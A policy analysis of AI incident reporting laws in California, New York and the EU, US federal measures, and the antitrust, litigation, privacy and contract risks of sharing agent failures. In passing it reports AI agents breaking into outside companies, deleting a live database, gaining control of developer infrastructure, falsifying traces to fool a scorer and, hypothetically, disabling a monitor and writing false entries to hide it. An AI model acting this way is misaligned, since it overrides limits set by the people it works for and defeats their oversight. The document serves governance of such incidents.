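California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a scale that only large developers reach. These companies must report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The deadline is 15 days, or 24 hours from discovery if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury (Fischer and Presta, 2026, *AI Goes Off Script*). New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027 and allow 72 hours. The RAISE Act also established an agency called DIGIT to monitor incidents and enforce the law (Matias and Zhang, 2026, *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*).

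The three states define a critical safety incident identically. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) counts four categories, three of which require actual harm. These harms range from bodily injury to death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth category requires no actual harm, but it applies only if a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". An agent's deletion of a company's live database, as reportedly happened with Replit's agent, falls well outside all four categories.

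The EU's AI Act presumes "systemic risk" in any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of models with systemic risk must report "serious incidents" to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. They can sign a code of practice to help show that they comply, and the code sets specific deadlines. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other harm. They must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

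| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers that train above 10²⁶ operations | Developers of frontier models, defined largely by the resources used in training | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
| Trigger | Physical harm, catastrophic damage, or dangerous deception of the developer | Essentially the same | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; disruption of critical infrastructure; infringement of fundamental rights |
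| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at risk | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; two to 15 days under the code |
| Who reads it | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT | AI Office |
| Duty to pass lessons to other firms | None, apart from an anonymised yearly summary | None | None |
| Hugging Face incident | Below the threshold, according to officials | Not yet in force | OpenAI notified the AI Office |

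### How the Hugging Face incident fits

Only the fourth state category could cover OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, because nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited. California officials said the incident did not meet the threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief of 18 September 2026 from GovAI, an AI governance research organisation.

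Arnold and Llerena had examined the three conditions in July and found each one open to argument. It wasn't clear at the time whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The attack took place during a test, but the test was designed to measure hacking skill on assigned targets, not to provoke an attack on a real company. Arnold and Llerena thought the last condition, increased catastrophic risk, was the hardest to satisfy.

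METR's findings in August strengthened the case on deception, since some agents had falsified their own traces to fool an automated scorer. Lawyers could still dispute whether a scorer counts as one of the developer's controls. The last condition is as hard to meet as before. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta wrote that no agent's breakout had clearly met the states' definition.

More broadly, Arnold and Llerena object that this definition requires companies to draw conclusions before they report. A company often can't tell whether an agent deceived it, or whether the episode points to a larger danger, until somebody has investigated, and the report is supposed to start that investigation.

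The EU's rules did produce a notification, but it may have been voluntary in effect, because the AI Act's definition of a serious incident arguably doesn't cover the break-in either. The Commission's guidance includes cybersecurity breaches in the definition, but it isn't binding. According to Fischer and Presta, the AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. The investigation was probably still informal, because on 4 December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month.

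Other firms would not have learned of the incident sooner under any of the deadlines. OpenAI connected its agents with the attack on 20 July and announced it the next day. If the incident had qualified, the code's deadline for reporting a cybersecurity breach would have been 25 July, and California's would have been 4 August. An earlier warning would have had to be based on the message board that OpenAI staff saw in May or the security alert in June, and neither was close to qualifying as a critical safety incident.

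A short deadline would have mattered more in some other cases. OpenAI took a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached the country's Medicare statistics portal, and did so by emailing a general public inbox. It later apologised and acknowledged that it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its own investigation. Google waited nearly two months to say publicly that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and did so only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. A duty to report would address the delay only if it covered such incidents. The affected organisation also needs its own notice, because a regulator in another country can't secure its systems.

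### Where a report stops

Suppose a developer finds that an agent has been switching off a monitor and writing false entries to hide the gap. The company decides this falls into the fourth category and reports it to California. Under SB 53, the report must include the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The Office of Emergency Services may send the report to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or another state agency. The law doesn't list competing developers as recipients, and it exempts the report from public-records requests.

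From 2027, the office must publish an anonymised, aggregated annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed. Another developer with the same weak monitor might therefore first read about the incident in early 2028, perhaps only as part of a total, which is too late and too vague to help it find the fault.

Even if officials wanted to warn the other developer sooner, they might not know enough to do so. Arnold and Llerena point out that existing state laws require little more than a date and a brief summary. The summary would not have to explain how the agent switched off the monitor, or whether common software made that possible. Officials could ask the developer for more, but they would need the legal power to insist and the expertise to understand the answer.

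Confidentiality is the other obstacle. Some state laws restrict officials from sharing what they learn from companies' assessments of their internally used models, where many early warnings would probably appear. The EU's AI Act allows more sharing between governments, because Article 78(5) lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with countries outside the EU under suitable agreements. A report to the Commission could therefore reach US officials, but neither would have a duty to tell any company about it.

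Legislators chose to write the laws this way, and could change them without making the reports themselves public. A regulator could publish a notice that monitors should raise an alarm when they stop receiving data, without naming the developer, the model or the test. Arnold and Llerena argue that governments should be able to warn vulnerable companies where appropriate. A regulator with that power would have an advantage over an embedded evaluator because it wouldn't need the first developer's permission.

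*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* lists seven features that define a reporting system, including who reports, which incidents count, how the authority enforces the duty, and what happens after a report arrives. Current laws are fairly detailed about the first three, but other firms get almost nothing from a report once it arrives.

### The US federal process

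No US federal law clearly requires developers to report agents that break out of their limits. After Anthropic disclosed the visa applications and its other cases on 9 October 2026, the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, told developers they must disclose incidents immediately. Curi and colleagues called this a "reporting mandate", but *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) notes that the task force has no statutory authority.

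Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October. That began a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle AI. According to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, Emil Michael, a senior defence official, will build a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. Attendees did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

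Officials can still pressure companies. The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate* describes Michael's threat to use export controls and other executive powers. Large developers will probably take that seriously. But an engineer can't learn from a threat whether a blocked login is reportable, or by when, and companies that fear penalties have a reason to interpret an unclear demand narrowly.

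The day after the meeting, NIST (the national standards institute), the NSA (an intelligence agency) and CISA (the civilian cybersecurity agency) published a much more precise federal document. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents with limited human supervision. The practices may also apply to deployers.

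Several of these practices would have helped in the 2026 cases. Developers should limit an agent's network access to approved addresses where possible, and tell it clearly where its task ends. They should agree on warning signs and severity scores before anything goes wrong, run drills, and create a channel for outsiders to report an agent's behaviour. The final stage, reporting, has three practices: coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. Only the last is for a wider audience that would include other developers.

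The agencies also define a near miss as an event that did not become a control incident but presented "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so". A control incident doesn't require an outside victim, so the message board and forbidden internet access that OpenAI staff saw in late May look like one on their own. OpenAI would therefore have had an incident to report about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, although its staff would have had to recognise it as one at the time. Severity scores agreed in advance might have helped them do so.

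In early December the practices were still voluntary, and nobody had announced that Michael's reporting system was operating. The agencies list a scale for scoring incident severity as future work. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin about a May workshop with more than 400 participants, also lists incident information sharing and clearer responsibilities for developers, deployers and users as future work. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news page from a company that sells AI software, reports that the task force has urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents. Such a recommendation wouldn't by itself change the law.

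Under a 2022 law called CIRCIA, a separate federal rule would require operators of critical infrastructure, such as hospitals and power companies, to report serious cyber incidents. The rule was still waiting for White House review on 10 November (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). The Super Intelligence Force has also discussed getting critical sectors to report AI-powered attacks (Constantin, 2026, *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*). Both measures would collect reports from victims, who often won't know why an agent attacked them.

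### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI's brief, written by Zaheed Kara, starts from the fact that the public learned of the recent incidents through independent research and through disclosures by AI firms, breached companies and government evaluators. Mandatory reporting brought none of them to light. It makes seven recommendations to policymakers:

1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
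2. Include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways to attribute an action to a particular agent.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Test safe harbours that encourage early and candid reports.
7. Require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they do it, and make sure that lessons reach the whole industry.

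The first recommendation would do the most to produce early warnings, but it is also the hardest to write into law. By late September, developers were reportedly examining many thousands of unexpected episodes. If they had to report 30,000 of these and an official spent ten minutes on each, reading them would take 5,000 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work for one person. Most would probably be trivial. The agencies' definition of a near miss helps a little, but the phrase "reasonably foreseeable" leaves much to the company's judgement.

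A sensible law would require an individual report only when an agent got past a control meant to stop it, or would have if a person hadn't intervened. Companies could report the rest in periodic totals. These rules would cover the probing that OpenAI's responders found in June without requiring a form each time an ordinary filter blocks a forbidden command from an agent. The Frontier Model Forum's worry that broad duties could discourage early warnings is a reason to keep the individual category small. But the law should still cover near misses, because OpenAI's warnings in May and June didn't reach the public until after the attack.

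If a law required an independent investigation, a regulator, rather than the developer, could set its scope, which would answer the main complaint about METR and Redwood's work at OpenAI. Arnold and Llerena also support investigative powers because authorities often can't know which details they need until after a serious event. Even a long list of required fields can therefore miss details that turn out to matter.

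Full investigations are slow and few outsiders have the skills for them, so legislators would have to define which incidents are "sufficiently serious" to warrant one. Unauthorised access to another organisation's systems seems a reasonable starting point. It also seems reasonable to include near misses in which agents gain control of the developer's own infrastructure, as they did at OpenAI on 5 July, because an investigation at that point could still prevent the harm.

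The last part of the seventh recommendation would get lessons from the regulator to other firms. Somebody has to turn a developer's plan to repair its own monitor into advice that doesn't depend on that developer's software, and then send it out. The regulator is the obvious candidate, if it has technical staff. It could give the developer a short time to object to particular details, and then publish the general advice whether or not the developer agrees. Publishing is better than writing only to other frontier developers, because no regulator has a complete list of the deployers that may share the fault.

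The remaining recommendations support these three, for example by making sure that investigators have logs and know whose agent they are studying. GovAI's second point matters because many of the 2026 incidents happened in tests, before the public could use the model. Arnold and Llerena agree. They expect companies' internal models to be more capable than their public ones and to run with fewer safeguards in some tests.

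### Combining three kinds of report

Mandatory reports will always miss events below the legal threshold. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), a paper for CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, proposes combining them with voluntary reports and citizen reports. People and organisations usually make voluntary reports to a government agency or professional body. Citizen reports come from the public, journalists and watchdog groups.

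Dixon and Frase base their case on experience in other industries. Voluntary reporting in health care missed incidents and produced data that analysts couldn't compare. In cybersecurity, the US government has moved towards mandatory reporting in selected areas instead of relying on voluntary standards. Transport has investigation boards that look for root causes and use them to improve safety. Dixon and Frase want a similar board for AI, and a minimum set of information that every agency would collect and could add to.

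For agents, the three kinds of report would cover different failures. A developer would have to report an agent that broke into another company. A retailer could voluntarily report that a filter had stopped its agent from sending out customers' addresses. A website owner who noticed strange automated requests could report them without knowing whose agent was responsible. Cable and colleagues' discoveries in public records suggest that the last kind of report could be valuable.

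Under California's SB 53, members of the public can already report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, as well as developers. But the same high threshold applies, and outsiders are even less able than developers to judge whether an incident meets it. A useful public channel would accept a description of what the person saw and let officials categorise the incident. It would also need staff to compare reports, or the office could receive a website owner's complaint and a developer's log of the same incident without anyone connecting them.

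### Burden, duplication and who is left out

Companies can fairly object that more reporting takes engineers away from fixing the problem. Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple notice at first, with details after the company has contained the incident or when officials ask. Less urgent cases could go into periodic reports, which would also remove the pressure to rush an assessment just before a product launch. They warn that if the duty to report depends on a company's own risk assessments, and the law doesn't require those assessments, the company has an incentive to skip them.

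The present laws require little paperwork but considerable legal analysis. A brief summary of an incident might take an hour to write, while deciding whether an agent's conduct was deceptive and "materially increased" catastrophic risk could take several lawyers a week. A broader, simpler reporting trigger would produce more reports but could still cost a company less per incident.

Duplication will get worse in January 2027, when one qualifying incident could require reports to California, New York, Illinois and the EU, with deadlines from 24 hours to 15 days, on top of the federal task force's demand for immediate disclosure. If an agent attacked a hospital, the hospital might also have to report once the CIRCIA rule is in force. The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, has said that "a lot of attention" went into fitting that rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News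 Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). A single form that every authority accepts would remove most of the wasted effort in AI reporting too. The hospital's and developer's reports aren't duplicates, though, because the hospital's describes the damage and the developer's may explain it. Officials would learn most by reading them together.

The focus on the largest developers is harder to fix. Thresholds based on computing power are easy to check, and they spare small companies from duties they could barely meet. They also fit the break-ins of 2026, most of which involved large developers. But Matias and Zhang argue that such thresholds can't account for agents, whose risk depends on how independently they act, where they work and which tools they have. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that a worm, a program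 that spreads itself between computers, could be powered by publicly available models running on local machines, which no developer would have been watching.

Matias and Zhang want reporting to extend along the whole chain of companies that supply and deploy a model. They also think the RAISE Act gives some organisations a reason to avoid reporting, and recommend making reports easier to file and setting strong standards for conflicts of interest. For most deployers, a voluntary channel with a short form seems the right place to start, with a legal duty only for serious harm to outsiders. When a firm runs an open-weight model on its own servers, the model's developer can't see its failures, and none of the AI laws described here requires the firm to report them.

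## Legal risks of sharing

A company that voluntarily warns other firms about a failure usually can't cite a legal duty to report if anyone objects, as it could with a mandatory report. Competition authorities could object to the sharing, and injured customers could use the report in court. The report could also give away a trade secret, break a contract or reveal personal data. US law matters most because most of the developers and exchanges involved are American.

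### Antitrust

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) explains that courts treat a few kinds of agreement, such as price fixing, as illegal in themselves and judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm.

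Exchanges of information attract scrutiny because competitors who know each other's plans can stop competing without ever agreeing to. If two developers tell each other that they won't release their next models before June, neither has to hurry, and customers wait longer. In an article for the competition-policy publication ProMarket about an AI security consortium, Singh points out that the Justice Department believes exchanging information can break the law by itself.

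A failure report seldom needs to contain this kind of information. A firm can report that its monitor didn't read the helper agents' traces without revealing anything about its prices or output. It would reveal something if it added that it had moved a launch from March to June as a result, and another firm doesn't need that detail to fix its own monitor. The names of the affected customers and the cost of the repair are also revealing and unnecessary for the fix.

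The antitrust risk from sharing a failure and its remedy looks low. Felstead lists the sharing of incidents and near misses among the useful forms of cooperation between developers, and finds the hard antitrust cases in agreements to pause development. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that antitrust should not be a "roadblock" to legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information.

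Private plaintiffs can also sue companies and recover three times their losses. On 18 September 2026, four paying users sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI face lawsuit claiming AI slowdown harms subscribers* (2026). They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development and that this made subscriptions less valuable. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on the companies' own public statements, including Dario Amodei's remark that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver. A cautious lawyer who reads the complaint will want to check every message to a competitor, even though the suit does not concern incident reports.

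That lawyer has less official guidance than before. In 2000 the two agencies published guidelines on collaboration between competitors, with what the law firm Pillsbury calls "antitrust safety zones" for low-risk arrangements. They withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, saying the text relied on outdated policy statements and no longer reflected the case law. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, voted against the withdrawal. In February 2026 the agencies asked for public comments on possible new guidance, and the Justice Department listed information and data sharing among the subjects that might need it. Antitrust experts were still asking for guidance in mid-November.

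### Does antitrust law deter sharing, or do closed groups harm competition?

Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues that uncertainty about antitrust law discourages AI companies from working together on security. A researcher who finds a flaw that probably affects a rival's model has to ask their own company's lawyers before telling anyone. The lawyers need time because the answer depends on the facts, and a busy researcher may give up. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, testified that its members had been cautious about even discussing how to detect distillation, in which one developer trains a model on the outputs of another's. They had not discussed how to counter it.

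Meserole's testimony is fairly strong evidence because it describes specific conversations that did not take place. But it concerns distillation, where the obvious response is for companies to jointly refuse service to certain customers. That is much closer to a traditional antitrust problem than sharing a failure report is. The Forum also represents companies that would benefit from looser rules, and the article's authors run an institute that advised on a bill to loosen them.

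Singh worries more about how a closed group affects firms outside it. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave more than 40 large companies exclusive access to its Claude Mythos model so they could find and fix security flaws. The group included Google and CrowdStrike but not smaller browser makers and security firms, so Google could secure its browser while its smaller rivals waited. Singh argues that excluding rivals from such information could itself be an illegal restraint of trade.

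An incident exchange limited to the largest developers would raise a similar problem, since a start-up might keep running an agent with a flaw that six competitors had quietly fixed. Competition and safety are both reasons to publish the general lesson or open the exchange to any firm that accepts its rules. A group that does either has a much better answer to Singh, and its warnings reach more of the agents at risk.

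Much of the opposition to an antitrust exemption is opposition to a coordinated slowdown. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request "a ruse". Ferguson has doubted the companies' sincerity, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*, and the Trump administration has described the request as "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Companies can warn each other about a faulty monitor without slowing down. Supporters of incident sharing would do better to seek protection for it separately, because a proposal covering both will attract the objections to a slowdown.

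Official guidance is probably the most promising remedy. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collected antitrust experts' views on agreements to slow or coordinate the release of AI. Most opposed a formal exemption, and many wanted guidance from the agencies. One recalled a "long history" of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. If many experts favor guidance even for slowdowns, guidance on incident reports should be much easier to defend.

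An exchange can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a plan. Just Security objects that these letters often take months. That delay is too long for a single urgent warning, but an exchange such as SAFE would need only one letter, for its standing rules. Singh notes that the department issued several quickly during the pandemic for companies supplying protective equipment. Neither a letter nor guidance would stop a private lawsuit, but either would make one harder to win.

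A 1993 law, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, offers some protection against private suits too. It requires courts to judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason and can limit damages to the plaintiff's actual losses. Just Security considers the law a poor fit for informal contact between researchers, who rarely sign contracts first. A standing exchange with written rules could plausibly qualify, as long as its members don't use it to restrict output.

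### Lawsuits and privilege

In a US civil case, each side can demand documents that are relevant to the dispute and proportionate to the needs of the case, through a process called discovery. Suppose the freight company whose agent logged in with a stranger's password and exposed 300 customers' addresses sends a candid report to an incident exchange. If the customers later sue, they can ask the company for the report, its drafts and the engineers' messages about it. They can also subpoena the exchange or an outside evaluator that investigated.

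Two rules can keep some of this material private. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a company and its lawyers made to get or give legal advice. The work-product rule covers documents that a company or its lawyers prepare because they expect litigation. A court can still order the company to hand over factual material from these documents if the other side has a substantial need for it and no reasonable alternative.

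Neither rule protects the underlying facts from disclosure. If an engineer tells the company's lawyer that nobody had checked the agent's access to old email, the customers can't demand an account of that conversation, but they can ask the engineer under oath whether anybody had checked.

A company that sends its lawyer's analysis to other firms generally gives up attorney-client privilege over it, because the analysis is no longer confidential. But the company usually keeps work-product protection for a document unless it shows the document to an opponent or makes it much easier for an opponent to obtain.

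In US lawsuits, whether a company can keep a report on a data breach private can depend heavily on why the report was written. After hackers broke into Capital One in 2019, the bank's law firm hired Mandiant, a security company, to investigate. A federal court ordered the bank to give Mandiant's report to the plaintiffs. Capital One had already been paying Mandiant for similar work, and it had shared the report with about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountant. The court concluded that the bank would have commissioned much the same report without any lawsuit. Target ran two investigations after its 2013 breach, one for ordinary business purposes and one to help its lawyers, and a court let it keep most of the second investigation private.

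A report written to help other firms is much more like Capital One's. A company should assume that a plaintiff could obtain it, and should follow Target by having engineers write a factual account to share while the lawyers keep their assessment of fault private. The shared account should include facts that are useful to other firms, such as "The agent could read email going back six years", and leave out judgements that help only the plaintiff, such as "We should have known better". The drawback is that two investigations take longer, and engineers who know that lawyers are running the second may say less in the first.

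US evidence rules already protect one part of a good report, the repair. A plaintiff can't use a repair made after an accident, such as an approval step added by the freight company, to prove that the company had been negligent. The plaintiff can still use the repair for other purposes, such as showing that it was feasible if the company denies this. Many courts do not extend the protection to the investigation that led to the repair.

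Most agent failures are unlikely to lead to discovery, because it happens only after somebody sues and most failures harm nobody outside the company. The freight company faces a substantial risk because lawsuits are common after a leak of customers' data, but a confidential report adds little to that risk.

Reporting a near miss can create a legal risk if harm follows later. Suppose a warehouse's second security check stops the agent in March, the freight company tells an exchange, and in June the agent gets into a different warehouse. The March report proves that the company knew about the danger three months before the harm. A firm that received the March warning and ignored it could also be accused of having known. Some lawyers might conclude that it is safer not to receive warnings. That would be a bad result, but not as bad as shielding firms that ignore them.

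Congress dealt with a similar problem in medicine through the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. Hospitals can send reports about errors to approved patient safety organisations, and plaintiffs generally can't obtain those reports or the analysis based on them. They can still obtain the patient's original medical record. An equivalent law for agents would protect what the freight company wrote for the exchange, but the customers' lawyers could still obtain the trace. Hospitals and patients have fought in court over which documents qualify for protection, so a law for agents would need to define an original record clearly.

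### Trade secrets

US law protects a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret and it has economic value because others don't know it. Publishing the secret ends the protection permanently. Showing it to someone under a duty of confidentiality normally doesn't, which is why a developer can let an embedded evaluator read its training records. Sharing it through an exchange with more than a hundred members is riskier, even if they all promise confidentiality, because the developer may struggle to show that its precautions were reasonable.

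Most useful lessons contain no trade secret. The hard cases are again failures that come from training. Suppose a developer's valuable method of scoring long tasks led agents to falsify results. The developer could warn that scoring only the final answer seemed to reward falsification, without revealing the formula, the data or the amount of computing used. A rival would get less detail, but could test its own scoring method for the same effect.

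Traces often contain other companies' secrets as well. The freight company's trace might include the warehouse's prices and the non-public system prompt of the software firm that built the agent. The freight company can be liable for disclosing these secrets, and it can't waive the other companies' protection for them.

### Confidentiality clauses

A contract can forbid sharing a report even if the report contains no trade secrets. An evaluator's confidentiality clause normally covers everything non-public that it learns, and the redaction terms it negotiates are exceptions. Deployers sign similar clauses with their model and software suppliers and with their business customers.

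These clauses usually allow disclosures that the law requires. That exception covers a mandatory report to a regulator but not a voluntary warning about a near miss, so a deployer may be allowed to report a disaster but not the early signs of one. A legal duty to report near misses would also bring those warnings under the exception.

A supplier probably wouldn't sue a customer over a short, anonymous warning, since its losses would be hard to prove and the lawsuit would bring damaging publicity. It could more easily end the contract or refuse to renew it. That threat may be enough to stop a small firm from sharing failures if its business depends on one supplier's agent.

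The remedy is cheap if the parties agree on it before anything goes wrong. A clause could read:

> Either party may describe the general cause and remedy of an AI agent failure to an incident exchange if the description does not identify the other party or include its code, prompts, prices or customers' data. The reporting party will send the other party a copy at the same time.

A supplier that learns of a failure can fix the product for everyone. But sharing the failure should not require the supplier's approval, since the supplier may be at fault.

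Employees who report a failure themselves have narrower protection. A federal law lets people disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It does not cover disclosures to an industry exchange, or reports of the many agent failures that involve no suspected violation.

### Personal data in traces

An agent's trace collects personal data because the agent reads whatever its task leads it to. An office agent looking for one invoice might open 40 emails, including one about a colleague's illness, and each email can end up in the trace word for word. If an agent breaks into another company's systems, the trace may also contain data about that company's customers, who have never heard of the agent or its developer.

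In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person, and the most serious violations carry fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Sharing counts as a use of the data, so a company needs a legal basis for it and must consider whether it is compatible with the purpose for which the company collected the data. Preventing a repeat of a security failure is a good reason to share data, but it rarely requires sharing people's names. The United States has no equivalent general law. It has separate laws for areas such as health and a growing number of state laws, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that break their own privacy promises.

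A record can identify someone even after names are removed. Anybody at the company may be able to work out who "the night-shift driver in Leeds who had surgery last week" is. In September 2025 the EU's highest court held that coded data can be personal for the company that holds the key without being personal for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify anyone. This makes sharing with an exchange easier. But the court also held that the duty to tell people who will receive their data depends on whether the data is personal for the sender, so a European firm should mention incident exchanges in its privacy notice before it needs to use one.

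A raw trace will almost certainly contain personal data, but a company can almost certainly avoid sharing any by sending a two-paragraph notice instead. This makes the privacy risk easier to control than the litigation risk. When other firms need more than a notice, the company can replace each person and account in the trace with a consistent label, so that "employee 1's password" always refers to the same password. It can also rebuild the failure with invented data and share the resulting test, which contains no personal data. The agent may behave differently in the reconstruction, so the company should check that the failure still occurs.

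### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

One US law already protects companies that share certain technical warnings. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) explains that the law lets private organisations voluntarily share information about cyber threats with the government and with one another. Under the Act, private companies do not violate antitrust law by exchanging this information for cybersecurity purposes. The Act also limits liability for the sharing itself and exempts what companies send the government from public-records requests. Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Through September 2026* adds that the Act restricts regulators' use of the information.

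The freight company's customers could not sue it for sending a qualifying warning, but they could still sue over the leak. Under the Act, sharing information with the federal government does not waive legal privilege or trade-secret protection, but the Act does not extend this protection to information shared with a competitor. Before sharing, a company must remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat.

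In early December 2026, the Act was due to expire on 11 December. It had lapsed before, for about six weeks from 30 September 2025 and again briefly at the end of January 2026 (CNAS, 2026, *The Case for Long-Term CISA 2015 Reauthorization*). Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend it to 2035 through the annual defence bill (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the relevant committee, won't accept a long renewal without a provision on free speech (Roll Call, 2026, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*).

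The first lapse seems to have had little effect on how much companies shared, according to Computer Weekly. Perhaps they trusted their existing partners more than they feared a lawsuit, or expected Congress to restore the law. Either way, the lapse is a reason to doubt that legal protection alone determines whether firms share. It is weaker evidence about agent failures, because companies had ten years to build habits of sharing under the Act and have no such habits for agents.

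### Does an unprompted failure count?

The Act defines a cybersecurity threat as an action on or through an information system that may result in an "unauthorized effort" to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of a system or its data. The definition doesn't explicitly require a person to make the effort. The Act protects the sharing of defensive measures and of "cyber threat indicators", which include security vulnerabilities and methods of defeating a security control.

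| Failure | Does it fit? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A crafted email makes an office assistant leak files | Yes | An attacker exploits a vulnerability |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Very probably | The agents had no authority to enter, and they defeated security controls |
| An agent falsifies its own trace | Arguably | It depends on whether the trace serves as a security control |
| A coding agent deletes a database it had permission to use | Doubtful | The agent disobeyed instructions but may not have defeated any control |
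| Claude submits visa applications through a public form | Probably not | The form accepted submissions from anyone, and the department's systems were not compromised |

A court could read the definition more narrowly. A plaintiff might argue that software makes no "effort" of its own and that the company running it intended no harm. The better reading is that "effort" describes what happens to the system under attack, because a company whose servers are being probed needs the warning whether a person or software is responsible.

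Experts disagree about what the Act covers. Felstead sees "some merit" in the argument that it already covers the sharing of relevant research between leading developers, while Just Security says it does not cover the current risks from AI. *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a summary of a new bill from Senator Schiff's office, says that no equivalent protection exists for sharing AI threats. The disagreement is smaller when the parts of a report are considered separately. The Act very probably protects OpenAI if it tells another company which flaw in the package service its agents used. It is much less likely to protect an explanation of how training made the agents willing to use that flaw, which is what other developers most need.

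### The bill of July 2026

On 23 July 2026, senators from both parties proposed the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (Schiff and Banks, 2026). The Act would protect AI developers from antitrust claims when they share information or help one another with six kinds of risk. Just Security lists these as theft or weaponisation by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran; help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks; serious risks to critical infrastructure; substantial loss of the ability to oversee or disable an AI; autonomous self-improvement that creates one of the other dangers; and certain vulnerabilities to unauthorised access.

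Agents disabling a monitor might well count as loss of oversight, but a deleted customer database or an unwanted visa application almost certainly would not. The list makes sense for a national security bill, but most deployers would rarely have a failure serious enough to qualify.

The July bill offers an affirmative defence, which helps a company only once somebody has sued it. The company would have to prove that it acted in good faith and exclusively to address a covered risk, and it would need internal controls on other uses of what it learned. In *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, Representative Bob Latta proposed wording under which the exchange "shall not be considered a violation". Latta's version would reassure company lawyers more, but it is easier to abuse.

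The bill also covers coordinated delays in developing or releasing AI, if the companies notify the Justice Department first. Its drafters consider this necessary for safety, but it puts incident sharing in the same bill as the most disputed form of cooperation. The bill deals only with antitrust, which is one of the smaller obstacles to sharing failures. Larger ones would remain, because the freight company's customers could still obtain its report and its supplier could still enforce a confidentiality clause.

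### Designing a safe harbour

A broader safe harbour would need to cover each of these risks while still holding companies responsible for the harm they cause. The simplest way is to protect the act of sharing and continue to apply ordinary law to the failure itself.

| Area | What the rule could protect | What it should leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Antitrust | Exchanges about causes, fixes and tests | Prices, customers, release dates and agreements to delay |
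| Lawsuits | The report and the exchange's analysis of it | The original trace, and injured people's claims |
| Contracts | A general description, despite a confidentiality clause | Suppliers' code and prompts |
| Privacy | An honest mistake after reasonable efforts to remove personal data | Raw traces |
| Penalties | A reduction for inadvertent failures reported promptly | Concealment, recklessness and repeated failures |

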